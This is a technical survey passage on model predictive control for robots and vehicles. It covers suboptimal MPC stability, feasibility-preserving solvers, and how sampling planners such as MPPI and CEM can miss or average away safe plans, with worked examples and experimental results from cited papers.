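MPC is stable if the robot settles at its target and stays there. The standard stability proofs assumed that the solver finds the exact global optimum at every step, which a local solver cannot guarantee. *Suboptimal model predictive control (feasibility implies stability)* (Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings, 1999) established mild conditions under which MPC is stable without the optimum.

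The argument rests on the shifted plan that also gives recursive feasibility: the unexecuted part of the old plan plus one action $u_N$ from the backup controller. With an exact model and fixed constraints it is feasible, and its cost is

$$J_{\text{shifted}}=J_{\text{old}}-\ell(x_0,u_0)+\bigl[\,\ell(x_N,u_N)+\Phi(x_{N+1})-\Phi(x_N)\,\bigr]$$

where $x_{N+1}$ is the state that the backup action leads to. The designer chooses the terminal cost $\Phi$ so that the bracket is never positive, which means that each backup step lowers $\Phi$ by at least the stage cost it incurs. If the old plan costs 100 and its first step accounts for 8, the shifted plan costs at most 92. Any feasible plan at 92 or less will then do for the next step. The total keeps falling by at least the cost of each executed step, and since it cannot fall below zero, those stage costs must shrink toward zero. The stage cost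 is zero only at the target, so the robot approaches the target.

Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, turn this into a procedure. The controller measures the state, gives the shifted plan to the solver as a warm start, and accepts the solver's answer if it is feasible and its cost is no higher than the warm start's. Otherwise it uses the warm start. Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright (2011), in *Conditions under which suboptimal nonlinear MPC is inherently robust*, set the same two conditions and also require that, close to the target, the plan's cost be no higher than the terminal cost of the current state. This makes the actions shrink to zero as the robot approaches the target. They conclude that suboptimal MPC tolerates small disturbances as well as optimal MPC does.

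This largely resolves one concern from the previous section, because a controller stuck on the worse side of an obstacle still reaches its target as long as its plans are feasible and meet the terminal conditions. It also means that a failed solve is not necessarily an emergency.

### Where the fallback runs out

Many practical controllers have no terminal set because computing one is hard. Bobiti and Lazar (2017), in *Towards Parallelizable Sampling-based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, note that the designer can then append any action that keeps the plan feasible, but this gives up the stability guarantee. Such an action may not exist, as with the car that braked too late to avoid the wall.

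After a disturbance, the shifted plan may no longer be feasible, because the robot is not where the old plan put it. If the plan skimmed the edge of an obstacle, a gust that pushes the robot one centimetre in the wrong direction may be enough to make it infeasible. With hard state constraints, Pannocchia and colleagues have to assume that a small change in the state requires only a small repair to the plan. Allan and colleagues drop this assumption but have to make the state constraints soft, arguing that hard ones cannot be guaranteed under disturbances. Their guarantee of robust stability therefore does not ensure that the robot misses the obstacle. Pannocchia and colleagues add that even controllers designed for a known range of disturbances need some way to handle infeasible problems, because the real disturbance may fall outside that range.

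Moving obstacles, as noted earlier, can invalidate the shifted plan even if the robot has followed it perfectly.

Finally, the controller needs a feasible plan at the start, or it has nothing to shift. Bobiti and Lazar suggest solving the first problem to optimality, or drawing random action sequences until one is feasible. The first option can fail in all the ways a local solver can, and the second has no bound on how long it takes. Unless the fallback is invalidated, the theory requires this hard search only once, and the robot can often stand still while it runs. If an event does invalidate the fallback, the controller has to search again while moving.

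### Solvers that return only feasible plans

A controller that always used the fallback would carry out its first plan and then switch to the backup controller. To do better, it needs improved plans that are also feasible, and ordinary SQP does not produce these until it has nearly converged.

Bobiti and Lazar use a brute-force search that starts from the shifted plan and works backward from the last action to the first, trying sampled replacements for one action at a time. It keeps a replacement only if the whole plan still meets every constraint and the change lowers the objective. Whenever time runs out, the current plan is feasible and no worse than the shifted plan. Computation grows with the square of the horizon and linearly with the number of samples.

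*Inherently robust suboptimal MPC for autonomous racing with anytime feasible SQP* (Numerow, Zanelli and colleagues, 2024) modifies SQP and uses it to drive 1:28 scale miniature race cars. An outer loop computes all the derivatives, which is the computationally demanding part. An inner loop keeps those derivatives fixed, re-evaluates only the constraints, and solves the quadratic program again until the plan stops changing. In the speed-limit example, the inner loop keeps the slope of 4 from $v=2$ and produces 1.25, 1.109, 1.052 and 1.025, roughly halving the excess each time. Once the inner loop has converged, the plan satisfies the true nonlinear constraints. It is not optimal, because the objective's slopes are out of date, but further outer iterations can improve it.

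"Anytime" thus means after any outer iteration. The controller cannot interrupt the inner loop and expect a feasible plan.

The cars drove on a track 46 cm wide, and the controller computed 30 new plans per second. One outer iteration took 8 milliseconds on average on a laptop, 1.27 to 1.58 times as long as a single standard SQP step, depending on the experiment. Ipopt took more than three times as long as the new method. The inner loop failed to converge on 1.8% to 4.0% of the problems, and the controller then used the shifted plan. The failure rate was highest in the simulation with the strongest noise, which displaced the car by up to 8 cm in each direction. The averages for runtime and cost exclude the failed cases.

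For the terminal set, Numerow and colleagues computed one complete feasible lap in advance and required every plan to end exactly where the car would be on that lap at that moment. The shifted plan can then always continue along the precomputed lap. They prove that the problem stays feasible even if the solver fails $M$ times in a row and the car drives on old actions throughout, as long as no single disturbance exceeds some $\delta$. The proof allows any positive $\delta$ up to

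$$\frac{\rho-\sigma}{L_w\,L_x^{\,N-k}\,\bigl(1+L_x+\dots+L_x^{\,M-1}\bigr)}$$

Here $\rho$ is how far the car can be from the precomputed lap and still return to it exactly within $k$ steps, using actions within the limits. Without disturbances, the car is at most $\sigma$ from the lap when that recovery has to begin. $L_x$ is the largest factor by which one step can magnify a difference between two states, and $L_w$ is the corresponding factor for the disturbance. If $L_x$ is 1.1 and everything else stays the same, tolerating five failures in a row instead of one cuts the allowed disturbance by a factor of six.

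So the result does not cover an arbitrary run of failures in arbitrary conditions, and Numerow and colleagues do not calculate $\delta$ for their car. A "feasible" plan can also cross the track boundaries, because these are soft constraints, while the limits on torque and steering and the requirement to end on the lap are hard. The theorem guarantees that the controller will have a plan, but with disturbances the car may leave the track by an amount that grows in proportion to them.

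### How many iterations are enough

Liao-McPherson and colleagues ask less of each plan. They accept unfinished, possibly infeasible iterates and show that the error stays small if the solver does enough work per period. Let $e_k$ be the distance between the solver's current estimate and the exact solution at step $k$. In each period, the state moves by some $\Delta x_k$, which shifts the exact solution by at most $b\,\|\Delta x_k\|$. Then $\ell$ iterations close part of the gap:

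$$\|e_{k+1}\|\le a(\ell)\,\bigl(\|e_k\|+b\,\|\Delta x_k\|\bigr)$$

If each iteration halves the error, $a(\ell)=0.5^{\ell}$. With one iteration per period, the error settles at no more than the distance the solution moves per period. With two iterations, this bound falls to a third of that distance, and with three, to a seventh.

Liao-McPherson and colleagues use this bound to show that some finite number of iterations per period is enough for stability. A possibly larger number keeps the state inside a region where the constraints hold, if the first guess is accurate enough, the robot starts in that region and the disturbances are small. They expect the theory's numbers to be too conservative for certifying a controller.

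The inequality also holds only while the estimate lies within the solver's convergence radius and the exact solution changes smoothly with the state. Both conditions fail in the problem cases from the previous section. When the left-hand local optimum disappears and the best plan jumps to the right, the solution does not change smoothly. The theory also excludes the rectangle constraint on which acados failed, because that constraint does not satisfy the required linear independence condition.

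In their example, a sedan changes lanes at 30 m/s in gusting side wind, with a yaw limit of 7 degrees. One iteration per control period gave nearly the same path as full optimization, and with two iterations the yaw limit held exactly despite the wind. But even the single iteration took 67 milliseconds on average in the MATLAB implementation, longer than the 40-millisecond control period.

Another way to keep the error small is to shorten the period, which gives the state less time to move. In *Suboptimal and Reduced-Order MPC via Timescale Separation*, Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026) prove that a fixed, finite number of iterations per period gives both recursive feasibility and stability if the controller samples fast enough. They tested the scheme on a simulated two-link arm with a motor at only one joint. The proof assumes the period can be chosen freely, but on a real computer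 it cannot be shorter than the time the iterations take.

van Leeuwen and Kolmanovsky (2024), in *Suboptimal Model Predictive Control with a Computation Governor*, build the solver's error into the constraints. The controller asks for slightly stricter limits than the real ones and stops once the remaining error is smaller than the difference. Applied to the speed limit, this could mean solving for $v^2\le 0.9$. The first iterate from $v=2$ is 1.225 and the second is 0.980, which already satisfies the true limit, so two steps suffice. The price is that a fully converged solution would drive at 0.949 rather than 1. Their controller also moves its target gradually, so that the solver has less to catch up with. The guarantees cover linear models with quadratic costs, where the planning problem is convex.

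### Doing the hard part in advance

Olucak and colleagues remove the planning horizon altogether. Before the robot starts, they compute two polynomials. The first, $\hat V(x)$, is an upper estimate of the cost of getting from state $x$ to the target. The second, $\hat h(x)$, is negative inside a region from which the robot can stay safe forever and zero on its boundary. The online problem then concerns only the current action:

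$$\min_{u\in\mathcal U}\;\ell(x,u)+\nabla\hat V(x)^{\top}f(x,u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\nabla\hat h(x)^{\top}f(x,u)\le\alpha\bigl(-\hat h(x)\bigr)$$

In this formula $f$ gives the rate at which the state changes, not the next state. The constraint limits how fast the state may approach the boundary. If a robot commands its speed $u$ toward a wall at $p=10$, with $\hat h=p-10$ and $\alpha(s)=0.5\,s$, the constraint becomes $u\le 0.5\,(10-p)$, which allows at most 2 m/s at 4 m from the wall and 0 m/s at the wall. For a quadratic stage cost and a model that is linear in the action, the optimization problem is a small convex quadratic program, and solvers for such programs have known bounds on the number of iterations. Some safety filters use the same kind of inequality.

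Olucak and colleagues prove that the program has a solution everywhere in the safe region, and that the state stays in that region and converges to the target. They assume an exact model, a single fixed target, and the existence of a continuous control law that keeps the state in the region and lowers $\hat V$ fast enough. The offline computation has to find such a law together with the polynomials. This search is itself nonconvex, but because it runs offline, a failure delays the engineers without endangering the spacecraft.

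The simulated satellite had the mass properties of the Hubble telescope, and its controller updated ten times per second. Over three large rotations, full MPC with Ipopt took about one second per solve on average and almost 12 seconds in the worst case. Real-time iteration averaged 51 milliseconds but once took 586, nearly six times the 100 milliseconds available. The new scheme never took longer than 0.02 milliseconds, after 72 seconds of preparation. In a second test, the satellite had to keep its telescope at least 20 degrees away from a forbidden direction, and none of 100 random starts inside the safe region led to a violation.

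The simulated satellite followed the same equations as the controller's model, so these runs provide evidence about speed and the quality of the polynomials, but little about errors in the model. The theorem also assumes that the action changes continuously, while the simulated controller held each action for a tenth of a second. The safe region is fixed before launch, so it does not account for obstacles that appear later.

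### A network in place of the solver

A neural network can also learn in advance from a solver's answers. Pillitteri and Bemporad compared two such networks on a three-link arm that moves in a vertical plane under gravity, with joint torque limits of 50, 50 and 20 newton metres. Ipopt supplied 100,000 training examples. One network learned to output the first action directly. The other learned to correct the cost function of a small quadratic program, which a solver then used to compute the first action. The program has hard constraints on torque and acceleration and soft constraints on joint position and speed.

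Each of the 100 test scenarios started from a random pose at rest and gave the arm 4 seconds to reach a random target.

| Controller | Scenarios converged | Mean solve time (ms) | Largest torque violation (N m) | Largest joint speed violation (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with quadratic program | 100 | 0.116 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Real-time iteration (acados) | 88 | 2.453 | below $10^{-10}$ | 3.30 |
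| Ipopt | 100, by selection | 211.8 | about $10^{-7}$ | 2.65 |
| Direct network | 73 | 0.095 | 46.3 | 2.56 |

Real-time iteration diverged in 12 scenarios, and in one case the arm's hand was still more than a metre from its target. Yet it never broke a torque limit by more than a rounding error, probably because linearizing the torque constraint is exact for the first action. The current state is known, and for a known state the torque is a linear function of the joint acceleration.

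The direct network failed at both. Its worst violation was 46.3 newton metres, which would bring the torque to nearly twice the larger limit or more than three times the smaller one. Its training represented the limits only through examples and penalties, and nothing enforced them afterwards. However, the direct network also lacked the hand-derived cost terms that the other network corrected, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of enforcing the limits. The missing terms may account for some of the 27 scenarios in which the direct network did not converge.

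All four controllers exceeded the joint speed limit, including Ipopt, which ran to convergence, so early stopping cannot explain all the violations. Pillitteri and Bemporad discarded and replaced every scenario in which Ipopt failed, which guaranteed its perfect score. The other three controllers' performance on those harder scenarios is unknown.

The final quadratic program guarantees the hard limits for one action at a time. This is enough for torque, because obeying a motor's limit now doesn't make it harder to obey later, but it isn't enough for obstacles. A car travelling at 20 m/s with a wall 15 m away will hit the wall even if its next action satisfies every motor limit.

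## Sampling planners that miss the safe plans or average them away

Sampling planners draw many random action sequences, use the model to predict where each one leads, score the results, and build a plan from the sequences that scored well. They do not use slopes, so they can easily handle the rectangle that acados could not. They only have to check whether a predicted position lies inside it. Some samples may also pass an obstacle on the opposite side from the current plan, which a gradient-based search rarely does. Yet the two most common methods, MPPI and CEM, can both miss a safe plan, either because none of the samples is safe or because the planner averages safe samples into an unsafe plan.

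### How MPPI and CEM build a plan

Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, used MPPI to drive a one-fifth-scale car fast around a dirt track. The controller starts from an action sequence $u$, usually the previous plan shifted forward in time. In each control period it

1. draws $K$ sequences of random changes, $\varepsilon^1,\dots,\varepsilon^K$, from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero,
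2. simulates each sequence $u+\varepsilon^k$ and adds up its cost $S_k$, including penalties for broken constraints,
3. gives each sample a weight $w_k$ that falls exponentially with its cost,
4. adds the weighted average of the changes to $u$, and
5. executes the first action and shifts the rest forward.

Leaving out a small term for control effort, steps 3 and 4 are

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-S_k/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{-S_j/\lambda}},\qquad u\;\leftarrow\;u+\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\varepsilon^k$$

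The temperature $\lambda$ sets how strongly the average favours low-cost samples. If two samples have costs of 10 and 12, they get 88% and 12% of the weight at $\lambda=1$, and 55% and 45% at $\lambda=10$. At $\lambda=0.2$, the second sample gets almost no weight. Williams and colleagues found that when nearly all the weights are zero, the update jumps between solutions instead of converging. *Information-Theoretic Adaptive Cooling for Deterministic MPPI via Entropy Feedback* (2026) adjusts the temperature during the search according to how unevenly the weights are spread.

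In every control period, the planner simulates 1,200 samples that look 2.5 seconds ahead. At 40 control periods per second, this requires about 4.8 million evaluations of the car model every second, which Williams and colleagues ran on a graphics processor.

CEM ranks its samples instead of weighting them. As Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning*, the planner

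1. draws action sequences from a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and standard deviation for each action,
2. simulates and scores them,
3. keeps the best few, called the elites,
4. refits the means and standard deviations to the elites, and
5. repeats steps 1 to 4 a fixed number of times, then executes the first action of the final mean.

The distribution usually narrows with each round, while standard MPPI keeps the spread fixed. In the basic versions of both methods, a constraint on the state affects the result only through the cost. (Some versions of CEM use constraint violations directly when they select the elites.)

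### When no sample is safe

If a share $p$ of the distribution is safe, the chance that $K$ independent samples include no safe one is

$$(1-p)^K$$

With $p=1\%$, this is about 55% for 60 samples, 8% for 250 and 0.004% for 1,000. The planner draws new samples each control period, so if $p$ stayed at 1%, a planner with 60 samples would miss ten times in a row only about 0.25% of the time. But $p$ tends to fall as a vehicle approaches an obstacle, because fewer random steering sequences turn it in time.

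A narrow gap makes safe samples rare. Suppose a vehicle must pass through a wall opening centred 2 m to the left of its current course, and the samples reach the wall at sideways positions normally distributed around that course with a standard deviation of 1 m. If the opening leaves the vehicle's centre 1 m of room, 6.1% of the samples get through. If it leaves 20 cm, 1.1% do. With two 20 cm openings in a row and independent positions at each, about 0.01% of samples get through both, and a set of 1,000 samples has an 89% chance of containing no safe plan.

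A longer horizon has a similar effect, because a sample has to stay safe at every step. Yin, So and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Beyond the Horizon*, analyse a simple case in which each action is drawn uniformly between $-1$ and $1$ and only the positive half is safe. With $N$ steps, one sample in $2^N$ is safe, which is one in 1,024 for 10 steps and one in 32,768 for 15. They prove that the variance of a basic weighted estimate of the best action grows at the same rate:

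$$\frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{2^N}{3}-\frac14\right)$$

Reducing the standard deviation of this estimate to 0.1 takes about 34,000 samples for 10 steps and 1.1 million for 15. MPPI divides its weights by their sum, so the formula does not apply to it exactly, but it has the same shortage of safe samples. Lengthening the horizon to avoid dead ends therefore makes safe plans harder to find. In a simulated drone test by Yin and colleagues, their planner's success rate rose with the horizon at first, then fell because the drone stayed safe but no longer got through a narrow corridor.

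The type of noise also affects which plans get sampled. If a planner draws each action independently, a push to the left at one step tends to cancel a push to the right at the next. Over 30 steps, independent pushes of typical size 1 add up to about 5.5, while 30 pushes in the same direction add up to 30. Most samples therefore stay close to the current plan, and few make the sustained turn needed to avoid an obstacle. Pinneri and colleagues draw noise that changes slowly over time and carry over some elites from earlier rounds. With 100 samples per step, their simulated robot hand picked up a ball and moved it to a target in 90% of trials, compared with none for a standard CEM planner. These trials measured task success and had no safety constraint, but they show how much a small set of samples can miss.

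Penalizing unsafe samples doesn't produce more safe ones, because the planner applies the penalty only after drawing the samples. *C-Free-Uniform* (2025) makes this point and changes the sampling distribution instead, using a map to spread samples evenly over the collision-free positions that the robot can reach.

Yin and colleagues repair samples while simulating them. When a sample breaks a constraint, they move it to the current state of a randomly chosen safe sample, and it continues from there with its own remaining actions. If half of all actions are safe, 30 ordinary samples have about a 0.1% chance of including one that survives 15 steps. With the repair, the search fails only if all 30 break a constraint at the same step, which happens about once in 70 million searches. On a simulated race track, the repair reduced the number of samples needed for the same collision rate from 190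 to 40. It cannot help once every sample is unsafe, and it may copy a sample that is safe so far but about to reach a dead end. They therefore combine it with a neural network that estimates which states lead to a later violation.

A harder test used only 30 samples, a 15-step horizon and a target speed of 12 m/s. Plain MPPI crashed in 98% of runs and CEM in all of them, while the planner with both additions crashed in 4%. A third variant, which drew samples like plain MPPI but penalized states where the car was approaching the track boundary too fast, crashed in 46%. Much of plain MPPI's failure therefore came from detecting the danger too late, not just from having too few samples.

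### A penalty that every sample pays

MPPI usually needs only one safe sample to avoid an obstacle. If each unsafe sample receives a penalty of 10,000 and $\lambda=1$, the safe sample gets practically all the weight. The plan may be jerky, since it copies a single random draw.

Without any safe sample, a fixed penalty has no effect. If every sample pays the same penalty $P$, then

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-(S_k+P)/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-(S_j+P)/\lambda}}=\frac{e^{-P/\lambda}\,e^{-S_k/\lambda}}{e^{-P/\lambda}\sum_j e^{-S_j/\lambda}}=\frac{e^{-S_k/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-S_j/\lambda}}$$

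where $S_k$ now stands for the task cost alone. Three samples with task costs of 4, 5 and 7 get 70.5%, 26% and 3.5% of the weight at $\lambda=1$, whether $P$ is zero or a million. The robot takes the action it would have taken if the obstacle were not there, and a higher penalty does not change that.

The standard code performs this cancellation explicitly. Williams and colleagues subtract the lowest sampled cost from every sample's cost before computing the weights, because very high costs would otherwise make every exponential round to zero. This leaves the weights unchanged, but the best sample always counts as having cost zero, even if it ends in a crash. In *Towards Efficient MPPI Trajectory Generation with Unscented Guidance*, Mohamed, Xu and colleagues (2023) warn that MPPI can return an infeasible plan when all its samples lie in a high-cost region. They address this by spreading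 the samples more widely.

The same thing happens in CEM, because adding the same number to every cost leaves the ranking unchanged. The elites are then the unsafe plans that do best on the task. CEM draws the next round of samples around them, usually with a smaller spread, which can make a safe sample even less likely.

A penalty that grows with the size of the violation does not cancel when every sample is unsafe, and Yin and colleagues rely on one in that case. A baseline controller in *COSMIK-MPPI* (2026), for a robot arm working close to people, computes its collision cost from the distance between the arm and its surroundings, counting overlap as positive distance. Applying the penalty at every time step inside an obstacle also distinguishes between samples, because a plan that enters later spends fewer steps inside before the horizon ends. This favours postponing the collision, which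 helps only if a later search finds a way around the obstacle.

### The average of two safe plans

Even when every sample is a safe plan, their average can be unsafe. Suppose a vehicle faces an obstacle and a single number describes its steering, with 0 meaning straight ahead. The values $+1$ and $-1$ clear the obstacle on the left and on the right, and any value within 0.5 of 0 hits it. If the samples at $+1$ and those at $-1$ have equal total weight, their weighted average is 0, and the vehicle hits the obstacle.

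If the samples at $+1$ have a total weight of $q$, the average is

$$q\cdot(+1)+(1-q)\cdot(-1)=2q-1$$

This is at least 0.5 only if $q$ is at least 75%, so one side must have at least three times the weight of the other. With equally many samples on both sides, the cost difference must be at least $\lambda\ln 3$, or about $1.1\lambda$. A low temperature $\lambda$ makes the samples more likely to meet this condition.

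More samples do not help here, because the average of a larger set points more reliably straight at the obstacle. If both sides are equally good and each sample lands on either side at random, a set of ten samples splits 75 to 25 or more unevenly about 11% of the time, while a set of sixty does so about once in 7,400 sets.

Yin and colleagues note that the average of safe plans is always safe if the set of safe action sequences is convex, but they call this assumption unrealistic for obstacle avoidance. Convexity does hold for simple limits on each action, such as a maximum steering angle, because the average of values below a maximum is also below it. MPPI can therefore produce a plan that satisfies every actuator limit and still hits an obstacle.

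Taking the mean at the end of CEM has the same fault. Suppose the planner has ten elites, five at $+1$ and five at $-1$. The mean is 0, which hits the obstacle, and the standard deviation is 1. In later rounds, a chance imbalance between the sides will often grow, because a mean slightly to the left produces more samples on the left. But real-time planners run few rounds, and Pinneri and colleagues used two for their smallest budgets.

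They point out that standard CEM executes the first action of a mean sequence "which was actually never evaluated". Their planner instead executes the first action of the best sequence it has scored. That sequence is safe in the model if at least one sample is safe and the penalty outweighs any gain on the task. In the last round, they also score the mean as an extra candidate, because precise tasks benefit from smooth actions and random samples are noisy. If the mean runs into the obstacle, the penalty keeps the planner from choosing it.

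MPPI with a temperature near zero also follows its best sample. Mohamed and colleagues note that predictive sampling, a simplified relative of MPPI that keeps only the best sample, can compete with established gradient-based methods.

### What it means for MPPI to converge

Repeating the MPPI update before acting does not necessarily make the plan safe. Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2026), in *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation—Maximization*, work out what the repeated updates converge to. Expectation-maximization is a standard statistical method for fitting a distribution when part of the data is hidden. They show that an MPPI update is one step of this method, applied to

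$$\ell(\mu)=\log\int p(u;\mu)\,e^{-J(u)/\lambda}\,du$$

Here $p(u;\mu)$ is the Gaussian that the planner samples from, with mean $\mu$ and a fixed spread, and $J(u)$ is the cost of the action sequence $u$, including penalties. The value of $\ell$ is high when samples tend to have low cost. If the integral is computed exactly and mild conditions hold, every update increases $\ell$ until $\mu$ reaches a stationary point, where the slope of $\ell$ is zero. The cost need not be smooth, so the result also covers penalties that jump at the edge of an obstacle.

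The theorem does not say that the final plan is feasible. The function $\ell$ scores the whole cloud of samples, while the robot executes the plan at its centre. Take the steering example and suppose that only values very close to $+1$ and $-1$ are cheap, equally so, and everything else is extremely expensive. If the samples have standard deviation $\sigma$, the exact update is

$$\mu\;\leftarrow\;\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

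With $\sigma=1.2$ and a safe starting plan at $\mu=0.8$, the first three updates give $\mu=0.50$, $0.34$ and $0.23$, and $\mu$ tends to 0. After two updates, the plan hits the obstacle. Each update increases $\ell$ because a cloud centred between the two safe values covers both better.

With $\sigma=0.5$ and a plan at 0.1, which hits the obstacle, the next values are 0.38, 0.91 and 1.00. The plan settles on one side under this narrower distribution and ends up safe. But once the plan is at $+1$, the other safe value is four standard deviations away, so the planner will hardly ever sample it, even if the left side later becomes blocked. Narrowing the distribution therefore reduces the risk of averaging the two sides but increases the risk of never finding the better one.

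Williams and colleagues call the MPPI solution globally optimal "in an information theoretic sense" if the planner can compute its averages exactly. The planner's Gaussian is then as close as possible to an ideal distribution that favours plans that score well on the objective. In a symmetric scene, the mean of that ideal distribution can lie inside the obstacle, so even unlimited samples would not guarantee a safe plan.

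Wang and colleagues show that with $K$ samples, each update improves $\ell$ only up to an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. They leave the behaviour of the full control loop, which replans at every step, to future work.

### DualGuard MPPI

Borquez and colleagues address both failures and measure how often plain MPPI collides. Their method, DualGuard MPPI, computes before the robot starts whether a collision is still avoidable from each state and which action best avoids it. The planner switches to that action whenever a simulated sample reaches the edge of the region where a collision is avoidable. Every sample is then safe in the model and contributes to the average.

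The average can still be unsafe, so as a second safeguard DualGuard executes the averaged action only if the current state is inside the safe region, and otherwise takes the avoiding action. This filter checks only the current state, so the planned path may still cross an obstacle, but the filter takes over before the vehicle reaches it.

The main test simulated a car driving at a constant 2 m/s in a 10 m square with 40 round obstacles. The car had 20 seconds to reach a goal, and the planning objective included a penalty of 10,000 for each time step inside an obstacle. The test ran each method on the same 100 pairs of start and goal. Every start lay in the safe region, so in each run at least one sequence of actions would have avoided a collision.

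| Planner | Collisions with 1,000 / 250 / 60 samples | Timeouts with 1,000 / 250 / 60 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle penalty | 50 / 69 / 89 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| Early penalty | 7 / 27 / 36 | 21 / 15 / 21 |
| Obstacle penalty with output filter | 0 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 19 / 30 |
| Early penalty with output filter | 0 / 0 / 0 | 26 / 31 / 45 |
| Shield MPPI | 0 / 1 / 0 | 17 / 21 / 36 |
| DualGuard MPPI | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 / 4 |

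The early penalty applies as soon as a collision becomes unavoidable, before the car hits anything. With 1,000 samples, this change alone cut collisions from 50 to 7, which suggests that most of the 50 were dead ends, for which the obstacle penalty came too late. The remaining 7 could come from failing to sample a safe plan or from averaging. Collisions rose from 7 to 36 as the number of samples fell, which points to the first cause, because averaging does not get worse with fewer samples.

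The output filter prevented collisions by correcting unsafe actions just before the car executed them, but the planner kept proposing more. The car cannot stop, so a timeout means that it drove around for 20 seconds without reaching the goal. With 60 samples, the filtered planner timed out in 30 episodes with the obstacle penalty and 45 with the early penalty. Shield MPPI, which penalizes a rapid loss of safety and then adjusts the final plan, timed out in 36. DualGuard timed out in only 4, because it repairs the samples as well as the output. In the episodes that every method completed with 1,000 samples, the other methods' average trajectory costs were 32% to 90% higher than DualGuard's, although the spread was large.

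In a second simulation, a quadrotor flew through a room with ten spherical obstacles from 100 random starting points. With 500 samples, the obstacle penalty led to 86 collisions and the early penalty to 70. Shield MPPI had 21 collisions and 10 timeouts. The two filtered methods and DualGuard had no collisions. The filtered methods timed out 32 and 35 times, and DualGuard timed out 25 times.

The 86 collisions are weak evidence about sampling. The penalty for being inside an obstacle was only 10 per time step, while the task cost was 20 times the squared distance to the goal, so at 5 m from the goal, being 5 cm closer offset the penalty. The planner also looked only 0.3 seconds ahead, and in that time the quadrotor could change its horizontal speed by only about 0.9 m/s along either axis. Borquez and colleagues attribute part of the result to the random disturbances they added to the actions.

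They also drove a real miniature car around a track, using 1,000 samples per control period and 50 periods per second. The two methods that relied only on penalties left the track at a tight turn, though the team acknowledges that more tuning might have let them complete laps. All the filtered methods stayed on the track. Among these, DualGuard averaged 1.10 m/s and the others 1.03 to 1.04. DualGuard took 2.5 milliseconds to simulate and score its samples, compared with 1.7 or 1.8 for the others, well within the 20 milliseconds available. They ran each method only once, for several laps, so the experiment does not give a failure rate.

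DualGuard needs an explicit model and a map of the obstacles before the robot starts. It also needs heavy computation in advance, so it is hard to use where the surroundings change quickly.

Plain MPPI sometimes performs better. In *MP-MPPI* (2026), a simulated drone using plain MPPI collided once in 100 flights through a dense obstacle field. A variant that guides the samples with motion primitives, which are short standard manoeuvres, had no collisions.

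### Keeping the sides apart

One way to avoid averaging left and right is to replace the single Gaussian with a mixture of several, each with its own mean and weight. In the steering example, one component can settle at $+1$ and another at $-1$. The planner then has to choose one component, because the mean of the whole mixture is still 0.

Wang and colleagues compared sampling from a single Gaussian with sampling from a mixture of two on a simulated car among several obstacles. For every update, they drew samples until at least 1,024 were feasible and rejected the infeasible ones. With one update per control period, the planner rejected 56.1% of the samples from the single Gaussian and 50.9% of those from the mixture. With five updates, the figures were 45.7% and 46.1%, so the mixture's advantage disappeared. These percentages don't measure how often the car collided. The procedure also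 hides the problem of missing safe samples, since a robot with a deadline cannot keep drawing until it has enough.

Their second demonstration shows a benefit that extra updates do not provide. Both planners at first favoured passing an obstacle on the right. The obstacle then grew, which made passing on the left better. The mixture still had a component on the left and switched to it, while the single Gaussian was already concentrated on the right and could not easily shift.

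Covering separate components takes more samples. If 1,000 samples have to cover the 16 combinations of sides around four obstacles, each combination gets about 62. If only 1% of those are safe, there is again a more than even chance that a given combination has no safe sample. *Uncertainty Guided Exploratory Trajectory Optimization for Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports a related trade-off. Methods that kept several alternatives outperformed plain MPPI in a cluttered scene but did worse in open space, because plain MPPI settled on one path while they were still exploring.

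*Unified Generation-Refinement Planning* (2025) uses a generative model to produce varied candidate paths. It selects the few that score best, runs a separate MPPI search around each and executes the best result. Each search therefore averages mostly over variations of one route. If the model does not generate a particular safe route, the planner runs no separate search around it.

The gradient-based planner by Lee and colleagues solves a separate problem for each combination of sides, so it never averages two routes. To avoid frequent switching, it keeps its previous choice of sides unless another scores clearly better. In 100 simulated runs through mixed traffic, it reached its goal without a collision 97 times, taking 35.5 milliseconds per control period on 16 processor threads.

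To save computation, they trained a neural network to propose the sides, so that the planner solves at most two problems, one for the proposed sides and one for the previous choice. This version succeeded in 90 of the same 100 runs and took 18.6 milliseconds on one thread. Three simpler networks, which received no information about the gaps between pairs of obstacles, succeeded in 80 to 83 runs.

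In another scene, with gaps too narrow to pass, all three simpler networks kept proposing the blocked side. The previous choice came from the same network, so neither of the planner's two problems included the open route, and the vehicle stopped in front of a gap until time ran out. If neither problem gives an acceptable solution, the planner has no fallback and applies the action from the last problem it tried.

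## Penalty weights and constraints that conflict

A planner that uses guardrail costs looks for the plan with the lowest total cost, and that plan may break a constraint even when a feasible plan exists. A better search does not fix this, because the violation comes from the objective. Whether it happens depends on the penalty's shape and weight. If two constraints conflict, the weights also determine which one the robot breaks.

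### Two penalties on one variable

Suppose a planner chooses a single number $x$. The task cost is $(x-2)^2$, which is lowest at $x=2$, but a hard constraint requires $x\le 1$, so the best feasible choice is $x=1$.

With a quadratic penalty in place of the constraint, the planner minimizes

$$(x-2)^2+w\,\max(0,\,x-1)^2$$

The minimum is at $x=1+\frac{1}{1+w}$, so the planner exceeds the limit by $1/(1+w)$. The excess is 0.1 for a weight of 9 and 0.01 for a weight of 99, and no finite weight brings it to zero.

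An absolute-value penalty charges for the violation itself, not its square:

$$(x-2)^2+w\,\max(0,\,x-1)$$

Now the violation is $1-w/2$ for weights below 2, and zero for every weight from 2 upward.

The two penalties have different slopes at the limit. Exceeding the limit of 1 by a small $\delta$ lowers the task cost by about $2\delta$. The quadratic penalty adds $w\delta^2$, which is less than $2\delta$ when $\delta$ is small enough, so a small enough violation lowers the total cost for any $w$. The absolute-value penalty adds $w\delta$, which cancels the reduction once $w$ reaches 2, the constraint's multiplier from the KKT conditions.

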